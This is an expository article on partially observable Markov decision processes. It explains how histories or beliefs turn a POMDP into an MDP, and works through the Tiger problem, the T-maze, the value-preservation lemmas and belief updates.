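# Turning a partially observable decision problem into a Markov decision process over histories or beliefs, and what it costs in learning, generalisation and memory

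## Why the latest observation is not enough to act on

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must act repeatedly in a world whose true state it cannot see. For example, a maintenance crew must decide when to stop a machine without knowing how worn its parts are, and a robot must pick a direction in a building where many hallways look alike. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) lists machine maintenance, bridge inspection, robot navigation, spoken dialogue and medical treatment planning among the model's uses.

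The standard theory of sequential decisions covers the easier case in which the agent sees the state of the world. An agent that can't see the state can instead treat its full record of observations and actions, or the probabilities of the possible states given that record, as if it were the state. This conversion is exact, so the standard theory then applies. The version with probabilities goes back to control theory in the 1960s, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. However, the record grows with every step, and a learner that treats each possible record as a separate situation has an enormous number of situations to learn about.

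### When the agent can see the state

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of:

- a set $S$ of states of the world;
- a set $A$ of actions;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, the expected immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$.

A decision process is Markov if, given the current state and action, the earlier history does not improve the prediction of the next state or reward.

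A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. We can also interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues for another step.

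The value function $V^*(s)$ is the discounted sum that the agent can expect from state $s$ if it acts as well as possible. A companion function, $Q^*(s,a)$, gives the expected sum if the agent first takes action $a$ and acts as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

An agent that has these numbers can act optimally by looking up the current state and taking the action with the largest entry. Every discounted MDP has an optimal policy of this form, a fixed map from current state to action, so remembering earlier states and actions can't improve the agent's expected return.

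Q-learning finds the numbers without knowing $T$ or $R$. The agent keeps a table with one estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. Each time it takes $a$ in $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in $s'$, it forms a fresh estimate $y$ of what the action was worth:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

This is the reward that just arrived, plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the new state. The agent then changes one entry of the table, mixing the old number with the new estimate:

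$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y.$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards $y$. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, states that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. This guarantee doesn't limit how many steps learning takes. In the survey's comparison, Q-learning needed 531,000 steps on a maze with 3,277 states.

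### When it cannot

A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state. It is a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \Omega, O\rangle$, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ and a starting distribution over states. The first four parts are those of an MDP. $\Omega$ is the set of observations, and $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability that the agent observes $o$ after action $a$ has taken the world to state $s'$. The rewards and transitions still depend on the hidden state. A sensor may be noisy, so that one state produces several readings, or too coarse, so that several states produce the same reading.

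What the agent does have is its history, the full sequence of observations and actions up to now:

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

If there is no observation before the first action, $o_1$ is blank. A policy for a POMDP can in general use the whole history. The simplest policy uses only the last entry, $o_t$, and two toy problems show what it loses by ignoring the rest.

In Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra's **Tiger problem**, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and lets it hear a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time and from the other side otherwise. After the agent opens either door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the problem restarts. The growl heard on opening a door comes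 from a random side, so it carries no information.

Suppose the latest observation is a growl on the left. Should the agent open the right-hand door? That depends on what came before, as Bayes' rule shows:

| What has happened since the last reset | Latest observation | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the growl came with the opened door | left | 0.50 | −45 |
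| One listen: left | left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two listens: right, left | left | 0.50 | −45 |
| Two listens: left, left | left | 0.97 | +6.7 |

The right decision differs between rows even though the last observation is the same in all of them. Opening a door has a higher expected reward than the −1 for listening only when the agent is at least 90% sure of the tiger's side, and a single growl never makes it more than 85% sure. The best fixed rule for choosing an action from the last growl is therefore to listen forever, which loses 1 per step. The optimal policy that Kaelbling and colleagues computed for the discounted problem is to keep listening until one side is two growls ahead. That takes 2.7 listens on average and, ignoring discounting, nets about +4 per round. A less accurate sensor requires more memory. If listening is only 65% reliable, the agent has to wait until one side is five growls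 ahead.

The T-maze in Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001) is a corridor of length $k$ with a junction at the far end. The agent starts at the other end, where a road sign shows whether the goal lies north or south of the junction. The goal's side is random in each episode. The squares between the start and the junction all look the same, and the junction looks the same whichever side the goal is on. A correct turn gives a reward of 4, a wrong turn gives −0.1, and either ends the episode. Bakker varied $k$ from 5 to 70.

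At the junction, an agent that uses only its latest observation has no information about the goal. Whether it tosses a coin or always turns north, it turns the right way half the time and earns an average reward of 1.95 instead of 4. It needs to remember only a single bit, but it has to do so for $k$ steps during which nothing suggests that the bit matters. In the Tiger problem the agent has to accumulate noisy evidence, whereas in the T-maze the evidence is noise-free and arrives once, long before the agent can use it.

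Randomness helps in some problems. Spaan describes a world, originally from Singh and colleagues, with two states that look identical. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and earns a reward of $r$, while the other leaves it in place with a reward of $-r$. The action that moves the agent is different in each state. With $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the best deterministic rule without memory is worth −8, because it earns $r$ at most once and then stays in the same state, receiving $-r$ at every step. Choosing at random is worth 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two actions and get at least 8, compared with 10 for an agent that sees the state. Since the observations in this world never change, the benefit of memory comes entirely from remembering actions, so a history has to include them.

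### What goes wrong for Q-learning

Q-learning can be run with observations in place of states, but its convergence guarantee relies on the Markov property, which observations may not satisfy. This property requires that, given the current state and action, the probabilities of the next state and reward do not depend on what happened earlier.

In the Tiger problem, the table entry for "heard left, open right" changes with the agent's recent behaviour. If the agent has been listening before it opens doors, the immediate rewards that go into this entry average −6.5. If it has been opening one door after another, the growls are random and the average is −45. If it has done some of each, the entry is a mix of the two. The agent also uses the table to choose its actions, so a change in the table changes the policy, which changes the mix, which changes the table again.

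Kaelbling, Littman and Moore report that Q-learning works well despite small violations of the Markov property, but they also cite simple environments, built by Chrisman and Littman, in which it oscillates. Even when the values converge, they generally converge to averages that depend on how the agent behaved while learning.

Policies that use only the latest observation are limited, so a better algorithm would not remove the difficulty. In the survey's example, an agent starts in an office and looks for a printer, and two stretches of hall look the same but require opposite moves. Every deterministic rule from observation to action takes infinitely many steps on average. The best random rule goes east in the hall with probability $2-\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.6. Finding the best deterministic rule of this kind is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all cases, and even the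 best rule may perform very poorly.

### What a summary has to preserve

So the agent needs some memory, and the question is how much. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) frames this question in terms of the agent state, $z_t$, which is whatever the agent keeps in memory. The agent updates it at each step from the old value, the action and the new observation, $z_{t+1} = \phi(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$, and chooses actions from $z_t$ alone. The agent state is therefore a function of the history. It counts as an information state if it meets two conditions for every history and action.

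The first is that it predicts the reward as well as the full history does. There is some function $\hat r$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r_t \mid h_t, a_t\,] = \hat r(z_t, a_t).$$

The second is that it predicts its own next value as well as the full history does. There is some $\hat P$ with

$$\Pr(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \hat P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

Together, these conditions mean that $z_t$ behaves like the state of an MDP with reward function $\hat r$ and transition function $\hat P$. Sinha and Mahajan show that if both hold, solving that MDP gives a policy as good as any policy that uses the whole history. A more convenient test for the second condition is whether $z_t$ predicts the next observation as well as the full history does. This is sufficient because the agent computes $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$, $a_t$ and $o_{t+1}$.

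The latest observation fails the first condition in both toy problems. The expected reward for opening right after observing left is −6.5 after one history and +6.7 after another, so no single number $\hat r(\text{left}, \text{open right})$ can equal both. At the T-maze junction, turning north is worth 4 or −0.1 depending on a sign that the latest observation does not show.

The full history satisfies each condition because setting $z_t = h_t$ makes the condition's two sides identical. Any POMDP therefore has at least one information state, and the agent can maintain it without knowing anything about $T$ or $O$.

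The conditions are sufficient for optimal behaviour but not necessary. For example, a T-maze agent's summary of its history might contain only the sign and the latest observation, not its position in the corridor. The agent can still act optimally by walking east until it sees the junction, then turning the way the sign indicated. But its summary fails the second condition, because a step east leads to the junction only from the last corridor square, and the summary does not distinguish that square from the others. Adding the agent's position makes the summary an information state. An agent can therefore need more memory to predict its next summary than to act optimally.

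### Everything, a belief, or less

A designer facing a POMDP has roughly three options, one of which is to keep the full history. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) calls it a classic result that any POMDP is equivalent to a fully observable MDP whose states are full histories. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, start their analysis from the same construction. It requires no model of the world, but the resulting MDP has infinitely many states even when the hidden world has two, because histories can be of any length.

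Another option is to keep a belief, the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. A belief is also an information state, and it stays the same size however long the agent runs. In the Tiger problem, it is one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. But the agent needs to know $T$ and $O$ to update the belief by Bayes' rule, and an agent that learns by trial and error usually knows neither.

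The remaining option is to keep a smaller summary, such as the last few observations, a coarse label that many histories share, or a vector that a neural network learns to update. Deep reinforcement learning mostly uses a learned vector. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason: computing the belief exactly takes too much computation in practice. A smaller summary takes less memory and is easier to learn from, but the guarantee of optimality applies only if the summary meets both conditions. An agent that keeps only its last ten observations and actions performs perfectly in a T-maze with a corridor of length 5, but no better than chance in one of length 70.

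## Building the version whose states are histories

An agent that remembers everything can treat its history as the current state of an MDP. Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, wrote out the transitions and rewards of this MDP and proved that every policy has the same value in it as in the original POMDP. They needed the result for a search algorithm that plans by simulating histories. They call this MDP the derived MDP. Ivanov (2025) calls it the trajectory MDP in *POMDP Categorization Based on Agent Memory*, and Mustakim and Lehnert call it the history MDP.

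### The construction

Take a POMDP $\langle S, A, T, R, \Omega, O\rangle$ with a starting distribution over its hidden states, and let $hao$ stand for the history $h$ followed by the action $a$ and the observation $o$. The history MDP keeps the POMDP's discount factor and has the following parts:

- The states are all the histories that can occur. If the agent observes nothing before its first action, every run starts from the empty history.
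- The actions are those of the POMDP.
- The transition function gives the probability of moving from $h$ to $hao$ after action $a$:

$$\tilde T(h,a,hao) = \sum_{s}\sum_{s'} \Pr(s \mid h)\,T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o).$$

- The reward function gives the expected reward for taking $a$ after $h$:

$$\tilde R(h,a) = \sum_{s} \Pr(s \mid h)\,R(s,a).$$

After history $h$, the hidden state is $s$ with probability $\Pr(s \mid h)$. Action $a$ then moves the world to $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$, and the agent observes $o$ there with probability $O(s',a,o)$. Multiplying these three probabilities and summing over all $s$ and $s'$ gives the probability of observing $o$. This is also the transition probability from $h$ to $hao$, because the agent already knows $h$ and $a$. Taking $a$ after $h$ can only lead to a history of the form $hao$.

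The result is Markov because the current history contains all the earlier states, which are the shorter histories the agent has passed through. Knowing them separately therefore can't improve the prediction of what comes next.

This argument also holds when the hidden state isn't Markov. The Markov assumption only makes the sums above easy to write. *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (2025) applies the same conversion to decision processes that have no Markov state.

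An MDP's probabilities must also stay the same when the agent changes its policy. In the Tiger problem, they don't if the state is the latest observation, but they always do if the state is the full history. The probability of a history is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions taken and a factor that depends only on the environment, as *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) writes it for a related model. The policy's factor is the same for every sequence of hidden states that could have produced the history, so it cancels when we calculate $\Pr(s \mid h)$. Two agents with the same history should therefore have the same beliefs about the hidden state, even if one chose its actions by tossing a coin.

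### Two steps of the Tiger problem

In the Tiger problem, the agent starts with an empty history and a 50% chance that the tiger is on the left. It has three actions, each followed by one of two growls, so the empty history has six possible successors:

- listen, left
- listen, right
- open left, left
- open left, right
- open right, left
- open right, right

If the agent listens, the probability of hearing a growl on the left is $0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.5$. If it opens a door, growls on the left and right also each have probability 0.5, because Kaelbling and colleagues made the growl after opening a door uninformative. The expected rewards are −1 for listening and $(10 - 100)/2 = -45$ for opening either door.

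Suppose the agent listens and hears a growl on the left. The tiger is now on the left with probability 0.85. If the agent listens again, the probability of a second growl on the left is

$$0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.745.$$

The first term is for a tiger on the left that the agent hears correctly, and the second is for a tiger on the right that it mishears. The expected reward is $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$ for opening the right door and $0.15 \times 10 - 0.85 \times 100 = -83.5$ for opening the left door.

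The same calculation gives the numbers for the other histories. Listening always gives −1.

| History | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Probability of a left growl if the agent listens next | Expected reward, open left | Expected reward, open right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.50 | 0.50 | −45 | −45 |
| listen, left | 0.85 | 0.745 | −83.5 | −6.5 |
| listen, right | 0.15 | 0.255 | −6.5 | −83.5 |
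| open either door, either growl | 0.50 | 0.50 | −45 | −45 |
| listen, left, listen, left | 0.97 | 0.83 | −96.7 | +6.7 |
| listen, left, listen, right | 0.50 | 0.50 | −45 | −45 |

The tiger's position appears in the calculation but not in the history MDP, which consists only of histories and the numbers attached to them. The fourth row stands for four histories that have the same numbers as the empty history, but the construction still treats all five as different states.

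### Every policy keeps its value

Silver and Veness's first lemma states that for every policy $\pi$ and every history $h$, the value of $\pi$ from $h$ is the same in the POMDP and in the history MDP. The proof starts from the value in the POMDP, which is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$V^\pi(h) = \sum_s \Pr(s \mid h) \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'}\sum_o T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)\,V^\pi(hao)\Big].$$

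The last term, $V^\pi(hao)$, doesn't include the new hidden state $s'$, even though future rewards depend on it, because $V^\pi(hao)$ is already an average over the hidden states the world could be in after $hao$. The terms in front of it weight those states in the right proportions.

We can now move the sums over hidden states inwards. The sum over $s$ of $\Pr(s \mid h)R(s,a)$ is $\tilde R(h,a)$, and the sum over $s$ and $s'$ in the second part is $\tilde T(h,a,hao)$. This leaves

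$$V^\pi(h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\Big[\tilde R(h,a) + \gamma \sum_o \tilde T(h,a,hao)\,V^\pi(hao)\Big],$$

which is the equation for the value of $\pi$ in the history MDP.

The rest of the proof is by backward induction. In a problem with a fixed last step, both values are zero after that step. If the two values agree for all histories of one length, the equation implies that they agree for all histories one step shorter, and so on back to the start. Since this holds for every policy, a policy that is optimal in one problem is optimal in the other.

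Silver and Veness prove the finite-horizon case. With discounting, the result extends to problems that never end, because rewards far in the future add little to the value. If every reward is between -100 and 100 and $\gamma = 0.9$, everything after the first 100 steps changes either value by less than 0.03, and a later cut-off makes this change as small as we like.

We can check the lemma on a three-step Tiger problem without discounting. The best policy is to listen twice, then open the opposite door if the two growls agree and listen again if they don't. In the history MDP, the growls agree with probability 0.745, and opening the door is then worth 6.68 on average. The value is

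$$-1 - 1 + 0.745 \times 6.68 - 0.255 \times 1 = 2.72.$$

In the POMDP, we can fix the tiger's position instead. Wherever it is, the agent hears it correctly twice with probability 0.7225 and wrongly twice with probability 0.0225, and the growls disagree otherwise. The value is

$$-1 - 1 + 0.7225 \times 10 - 0.0225 \times 100 - 0.255 \times 1 = 2.72.$$

### Simulated runs have the same distribution

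A rollout is a simulated run under a given policy. The second lemma is that rollouts from a history $h$ produce every history with the same probability whether they are simulated in the POMDP or in the history MDP. The POMDP simulator draws a hidden state from $\Pr(s \mid h)$ once, then moves that state forward step by step and emits observations. The history MDP simulator has no hidden state and draws each new history directly from $\tilde T$.

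The proof goes forward in time. Both methods start from the same history. Suppose that they reach some later history $h$ with the same probability $D(h)$. The POMDP simulator then reaches $hao$ with probability

$$D(h)\,\pi(a \mid h)\sum_s\sum_{s'} \Pr(s \mid h)\,T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o).$$

The double sum is $\tilde T(h,a,hao)$, so the history simulator reaches $hao$ with the same probability.

The POMDP simulator doesn't redraw its hidden state at each step, but the formula is still correct to use $\Pr(s \mid h)$ because, among all the rollouts that have produced $h$, a fraction $\Pr(s \mid h)$ are in hidden state $s$. This requires the first hidden state to be drawn from the right distribution, which Silver and Veness assume.

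A simulator that updates a hidden state is usually easier to write and needs less computation than one that samples the next history directly. By the lemma, a planner can run the hidden-state simulator, discard the hidden states, and treat the remaining actions, observations and rewards as samples from the history MDP.

### What a learner needs to know

A learner never has to evaluate the formulas for $\tilde T$ and $\tilde R$, which contain $T$, $O$ and $R$. It takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and adds the action and observation to its history. By the same reasoning as in the second lemma, the new history is a sample from $\tilde T$, and the reward is a sample whose average is $\tilde R$. An agent that opens the right door after "listen, left" receives either +10 or −100, but Q-learning only needs these rewards to average −6.5. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under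 Partial Observability* (2024) uses histories rather than beliefs because a learner can update a history without knowing $T$, $O$ or $R$.

The history as defined so far leaves out rewards. This is harmless if the agent never uses past rewards to choose its actions, or if past rewards don't help predict the future. In the Tiger problem they don't help, because the reward for opening a door shows only where the tiger was before it moved.

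Suppose instead that the tiger stays where it is. An agent opens the right door, and on the next step it opens the same door again if it received +10 and the other door if it received −100. The history after the first step contains only "open right" and an uninformative growl, so the formula gives an expected reward of −45 for opening the right door again. But this agent opens the right door again only when the prize is there, so its average reward for doing so is +10. Its choices depend on the first reward, which the history doesn't contain, so the policy no longer cancels out of $\Pr(s \mid h)$.

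The remedy is to make the reward part of the observation. Ivanov calls this change trivial and so leaves rewards out of the notation. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* defines the observation set as the set of pairs of an ordinary observation and a reward. This set stays finite if the reward takes finitely many values.

Recording rewards also matters when the spread of returns is important as well as their average. Mustakim and Lehnert state that a POMDP and its history MDP produce the same distribution over reward sequences, but this can fail if the observations don't include the rewards. Suppose a hidden coin toss at the start fixes every later reward at +1 or −1, and the agent observes nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return in the POMDP is either +10 or −10. If each reward in the history MDP is the average $\tilde R$, the return is always 0, which matches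 the POMDP's expected return, as the first lemma guarantees, but not its spread.

The history MDP also depends on the distribution over starting states, because $\Pr(s \mid h)$ does. If the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the first listen produces a left growl with probability 0.78 instead of 0.5. After that growl, opening the right door has an expected reward of +7.9 instead of −6.5. The best action after the same history can therefore differ even though the hidden dynamics are identical. For this reason, Mustakim and Lehnert build one history MDP for each starting distribution, which lets them study agents that train from one set of starting states and are tested from another. In the Tiger problem, the difference lasts only until the agent opens a door.

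### A tree without loops

Every step makes the history longer, so an agent can never return to an earlier state within a run. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this as the crucial difference between history-based problems and other MDPs with countably many states. The agent can see the same history again only if it starts a new run and the same things happen.

The states therefore form a tree. The empty history is the root, and each history has one child for every possible pair of an action and an observation. Hidden states can repeat, as when a robot walks in circles through a building, but the agent never returns to an earlier history.

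If the problem lasts a fixed number of steps, the tree is finite. A planner that knows the probabilities can solve it in a single pass from the longest histories back to the root, because the value of a history depends only on the histories below it. In an ordinary finite-horizon MDP, the best action in a state can change as the end approaches, so the policy also needs the current time step as an input. A policy over histories doesn't need this extra input, because the agent can work out how many steps remain from the length of the history.

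Without a fixed last step, the tree has infinitely many states. They are still countable if there are finitely many actions and observations, since we can list the histories by length and put those of equal length in alphabetical order. Mustakim and Lehnert use such a numbering to replace each history with a natural number, which gives an MDP on the natural numbers with the same transitions and rewards. But if the agent also records rewards that can be any real number, we can no longer list all the histories.

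### Why a fixed rule is enough

An agent that remembers its full history never needs to act at random, though some agents without memory do better when they do. If a policy randomises after some history $h$, its value there is a weighted average of the values of the actions it might take, which can't exceed the largest of them. Replacing the random choice with the best action therefore can't lower the value at $h$ or at the shorter histories leading to it, and no other values depend on that choice. Making this replacement at every history in a finite tree, starting with the longest, produces a deterministic policy at least as good as the original. For infinite-horizon discounted problems, the same follows from the general result that an MDP has an optimal policy that is a fixed map from states to actions.

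Sinha and Mahajan reach the same conclusion through game theory. An agent can randomise its action at every step, or it can pick a complete deterministic policy at random before the start and then follow it. Kuhn's theorem states that if an agent has perfect recall, meaning it remembers everything it has seen and done, then anything it can achieve by randomising at every step it can also achieve by picking a policy at random at the start. The value of picking a policy at random is an average over deterministic policies, so at least one of those policies does at least as well as the average.

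A small example shows why recall matters. An agent in a three-state world observes nothing, remembers nothing, and has two actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its best policy is to take the second action with probability about 0.39 at every step. This amounts to drawing a random sequence of actions, and some fixed sequence must do at least as well as the average. An agent that remembers its past actions can follow that sequence because it knows which step it is on. Without that memory, it has to keep choosing at random.

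The argument covers a single agent that maximises an expected sum of rewards with no further constraints. Adding a constraint, such as a limit on some expected cost, can make randomising useful again even with perfect recall. Although an optimal policy needs no randomness, a learner may still benefit from trying actions at random to find out what they do.

*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) points out that the optimal policy typically depends on the entire history, so writing it down, even when it is deterministic, can take space that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

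## Building the version whose states are beliefs

The history MDP treats histories as separate states even when the same decisions are optimal after each, as with the Tiger histories that all leave a 50% chance that the tiger is behind either door. An agent that knows the model can replace each history $h$ with its belief $b$, where $b(s) = \Pr(s \mid h)$ is the probability that the hidden state is $s$ given $h$. Histories that lead to the same belief then become one state.

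### Updating the belief

To keep its belief up to date, the agent needs only the old belief, its last action and the new observation. Suppose it has belief $b$ and takes action $a$. Before it observes anything, the probability that the world is now in $s'$ is

$$\Pr(s' \mid b, a) = \sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

The agent then observes $o$, which has probability $O(s',a,o)$ if the world is in $s'$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two numbers and divides by the total probability of the observation:

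$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}, \qquad \Pr(o \mid b,a) = \sum_{s'} O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

We can write the new belief as $b' = \tau(b,a,o)$. The history doesn't appear on the right-hand side because the hidden state is Markov, which means that once we know $s$ and $a$, earlier events don't change the probabilities of $s'$ and $o$.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the agent observes only whether it is on the goal. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. An agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. At the start, the agent is equally likely to be on any of the three non-goal squares.

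| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After moving east, before observing | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After moving east again and not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The agent never sees anything distinctive, but two failures to see the goal make it fairly confident that it is on the last square.

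A belief can also become less certain. In Spaan's example, a robot moves round a circular corridor with 26 positions and three identical doors. After it detects a door twice, its belief is concentrated near one position. When it moves again and detects only plain corridor, the belief spreads out, because the robot's moves vary in length and most of the corridor is plain.

### The belief MDP

The belief MDP has the same actions and discount factor as the POMDP. Its states are all the probability distributions over $S$. Its reward function is the expected reward under the belief,

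$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a),$$

and its transition function adds up the probabilities of all the observations that lead to the same new belief:

$$t(b,a,b') = \sum_{o\,:\,\tau(b,a,o) = b'} \Pr(o \mid b,a).$$

In the Tiger problem, let the belief be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Listening at 0.5 leads to 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability. Listening at 0.85 leads to 0.970 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.5 with probability 0.255. Opening a door leads to 0.5 whichever growl follows. The agent can therefore return to an earlier state, which can't happen in the history MDP.

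Kaelbling and colleagues note that the reward function $\rho$ looks odd, since the agent seems to earn reward just for believing it is in a good state. This is not a problem if the agent computes its beliefs from the correct model, because $b(s)$ is then the true frequency of state $s$ among all runs with this history. If the model is wrong, $\rho$ is wrong too. Suppose the agent thinks its hearing is perfect when it is only 85% accurate. After one growl on the left, it calculates a reward of +10 for opening the right door, but the average reward is −6.5.

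The agent needs to remember the full belief, although remembering only the most probable state would be simpler. If the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, the agent should listen, but if it is 0.970, the agent should open the right door, even though the most probable state is the same.

Several control theorists worked on this conversion in the 1960s. Åström formulated the finite-horizon problem in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), and Kaelbling and colleagues cite him for the result that an optimal policy for the belief MDP is optimal for the POMDP. Monahan's *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (1982) credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP model and Striebel with proving, for a wide class of control problems, that the belief contains all the information needed to make a decision. Most of these models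 had finitely many hidden states. Yuškevič extended the conversion to much more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, in *Reduction of a Markov decision model with incomplete information* (1976).

Beliefs can serve as the states of an MDP because the current belief and action fix the probabilities of the next belief. The sequence of beliefs doesn't have to be a Markov process by itself. Monahan states the theorem behind the conversion for a fixed sequence of actions, in which case the beliefs do form a Markov process. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024) points out that they may not if the agent chooses its actions from past observations in an arbitrary way, since the next action can then depend on more than the current belief.

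### From 1,024 growl sequences to 11 beliefs

Each growl in the Tiger problem multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. A growl on the left is $0.85/0.15 \approx 5.67$ times as likely if the tiger is there, and a growl on the right divides the odds by the same number. If the agent starts at 0.5 and has heard $d$ more growls on the left than on the right, its belief is

$$b = \frac{0.85^d}{0.85^d + 0.15^d}.$$

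The expected immediate reward for opening the right door is $10b - 100(1-b) = 110b - 100$.

| Lead of left growls | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

The optimal policy opens a door at a lead of two, even though a third agreeing growl would add 2.7 to the expected reward, because listening delays the next round. Ignoring discounting, an agent that waits for a lead of two earns about 4.0 per round, and a round takes 3.7 steps including the opening, which averages 1.08 per step. Waiting for a lead of three earns 5.2 per round, but a round takes 5.2 steps, so the average falls to 0.98. If the problem ended after one door, waiting for a lead of three would be better.

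Ten listens can produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different growl sequences. The belief depends only on how many of the ten growls came from the left, from 0 to 10, so there are only 11 possible beliefs. The 252 sequences with five growls on each side all return the belief to 0.5. If the agent can also open doors, there are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, ten-step histories, which lead to only 21 beliefs.

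The reduction is this large because the tiger stays where it is while the agent listens, so the order of the growls doesn't matter. If the tiger instead switches sides with probability 0.1 before each growl, more recent growls are better evidence. Hearing left and then right gives a belief of 0.38, while right and then left gives 0.62. All four sequences of two growls now lead to different beliefs, and so do all eight sequences of three. The number of beliefs an agent can reach may therefore grow as fast as the number of histories, even though each belief has a fixed size.

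### Equal beliefs have equal optimal values

Merging histories is safe only if the agent loses nothing by treating them alike. Let $V_k(h)$ be the best expected discounted reward the agent can get from history $h$ with $k$ steps left. The claim is that if $h$ and $g$ have the same belief, then $V_k(h) = V_k(g)$.

The proof is by induction on $k$. With no steps left, both values are zero. Now assume the claim for $k-1$ steps. If $b$ is the belief after $h$, then

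$$V_k(h) = \max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\,V_{k-1}(hao)\Big].$$

The equations for $g$ and $h$ have the same expected rewards and observation probabilities, because these depend only on $b$ and $a$. The longer histories $hao$ and $gao$ both have the belief $\tau(b,a,o)$, so by assumption $V_{k-1}(hao) = V_{k-1}(gao)$. The right-hand sides of the two equations are therefore equal.

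The cut-off argument for the history MDP also works here with an infinite horizon and discounting. The two histories have equal $k$-step values for every $k$, and rewards after step $k$ matter less and less as $k$ grows, so the infinite-horizon values are also equal.

In a finite-horizon problem, the two histories need to have the same number of steps left. Consider a four-step Tiger problem without discounting. An agent that has listened twice and heard the tiger on the left both times assigns probability 0.970 to the tiger being there, and has two steps left. An agent that first opened a door and then heard two growls on the left has the same belief but only one step left. The first agent should listen again, for an optimal value of 6.6, while the second should open the right-hand door at once, for an optimal value of 6.7.

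The result also applies only to optimal values. A policy can choose different actions after histories with equal beliefs, for instance by opening a door after "left, right" but listening after "right, left", and its values at those histories can then differ. Silver and Veness's lemma covers such policies because the history MDP preserves the value of every policy. The belief MDP represents only policies that choose actions based on the belief alone, but at least one of them is always optimal.

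Histories with the same optimal value can have different beliefs. In the Tiger problem, for example, the optimal value is the same whether the probability that the tiger is behind the left door is 0.15 or 0.85, because the two doors are symmetric. Some problems have information states that are coarser than the belief, because different beliefs can give the same predictions of rewards and observations.

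### Why the value function consists of straight pieces

There are infinitely many beliefs, so a planner can't go through them one by one. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) proved in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* that, with finitely many steps left and finitely many hidden states, the optimal value is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief. The planner can therefore represent this function exactly with a finite list of vectors.

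In the Tiger problem with one step left, let $b$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Listening is worth −1, opening the right door is worth $110b - 100$, and opening the left door is worth $10 - 110b$. Each value is a straight line in $b$, and the optimal value at each belief is the highest of the three. The listening line crosses the other two at $b = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$, so the agent should listen between those beliefs and open a door outside them.

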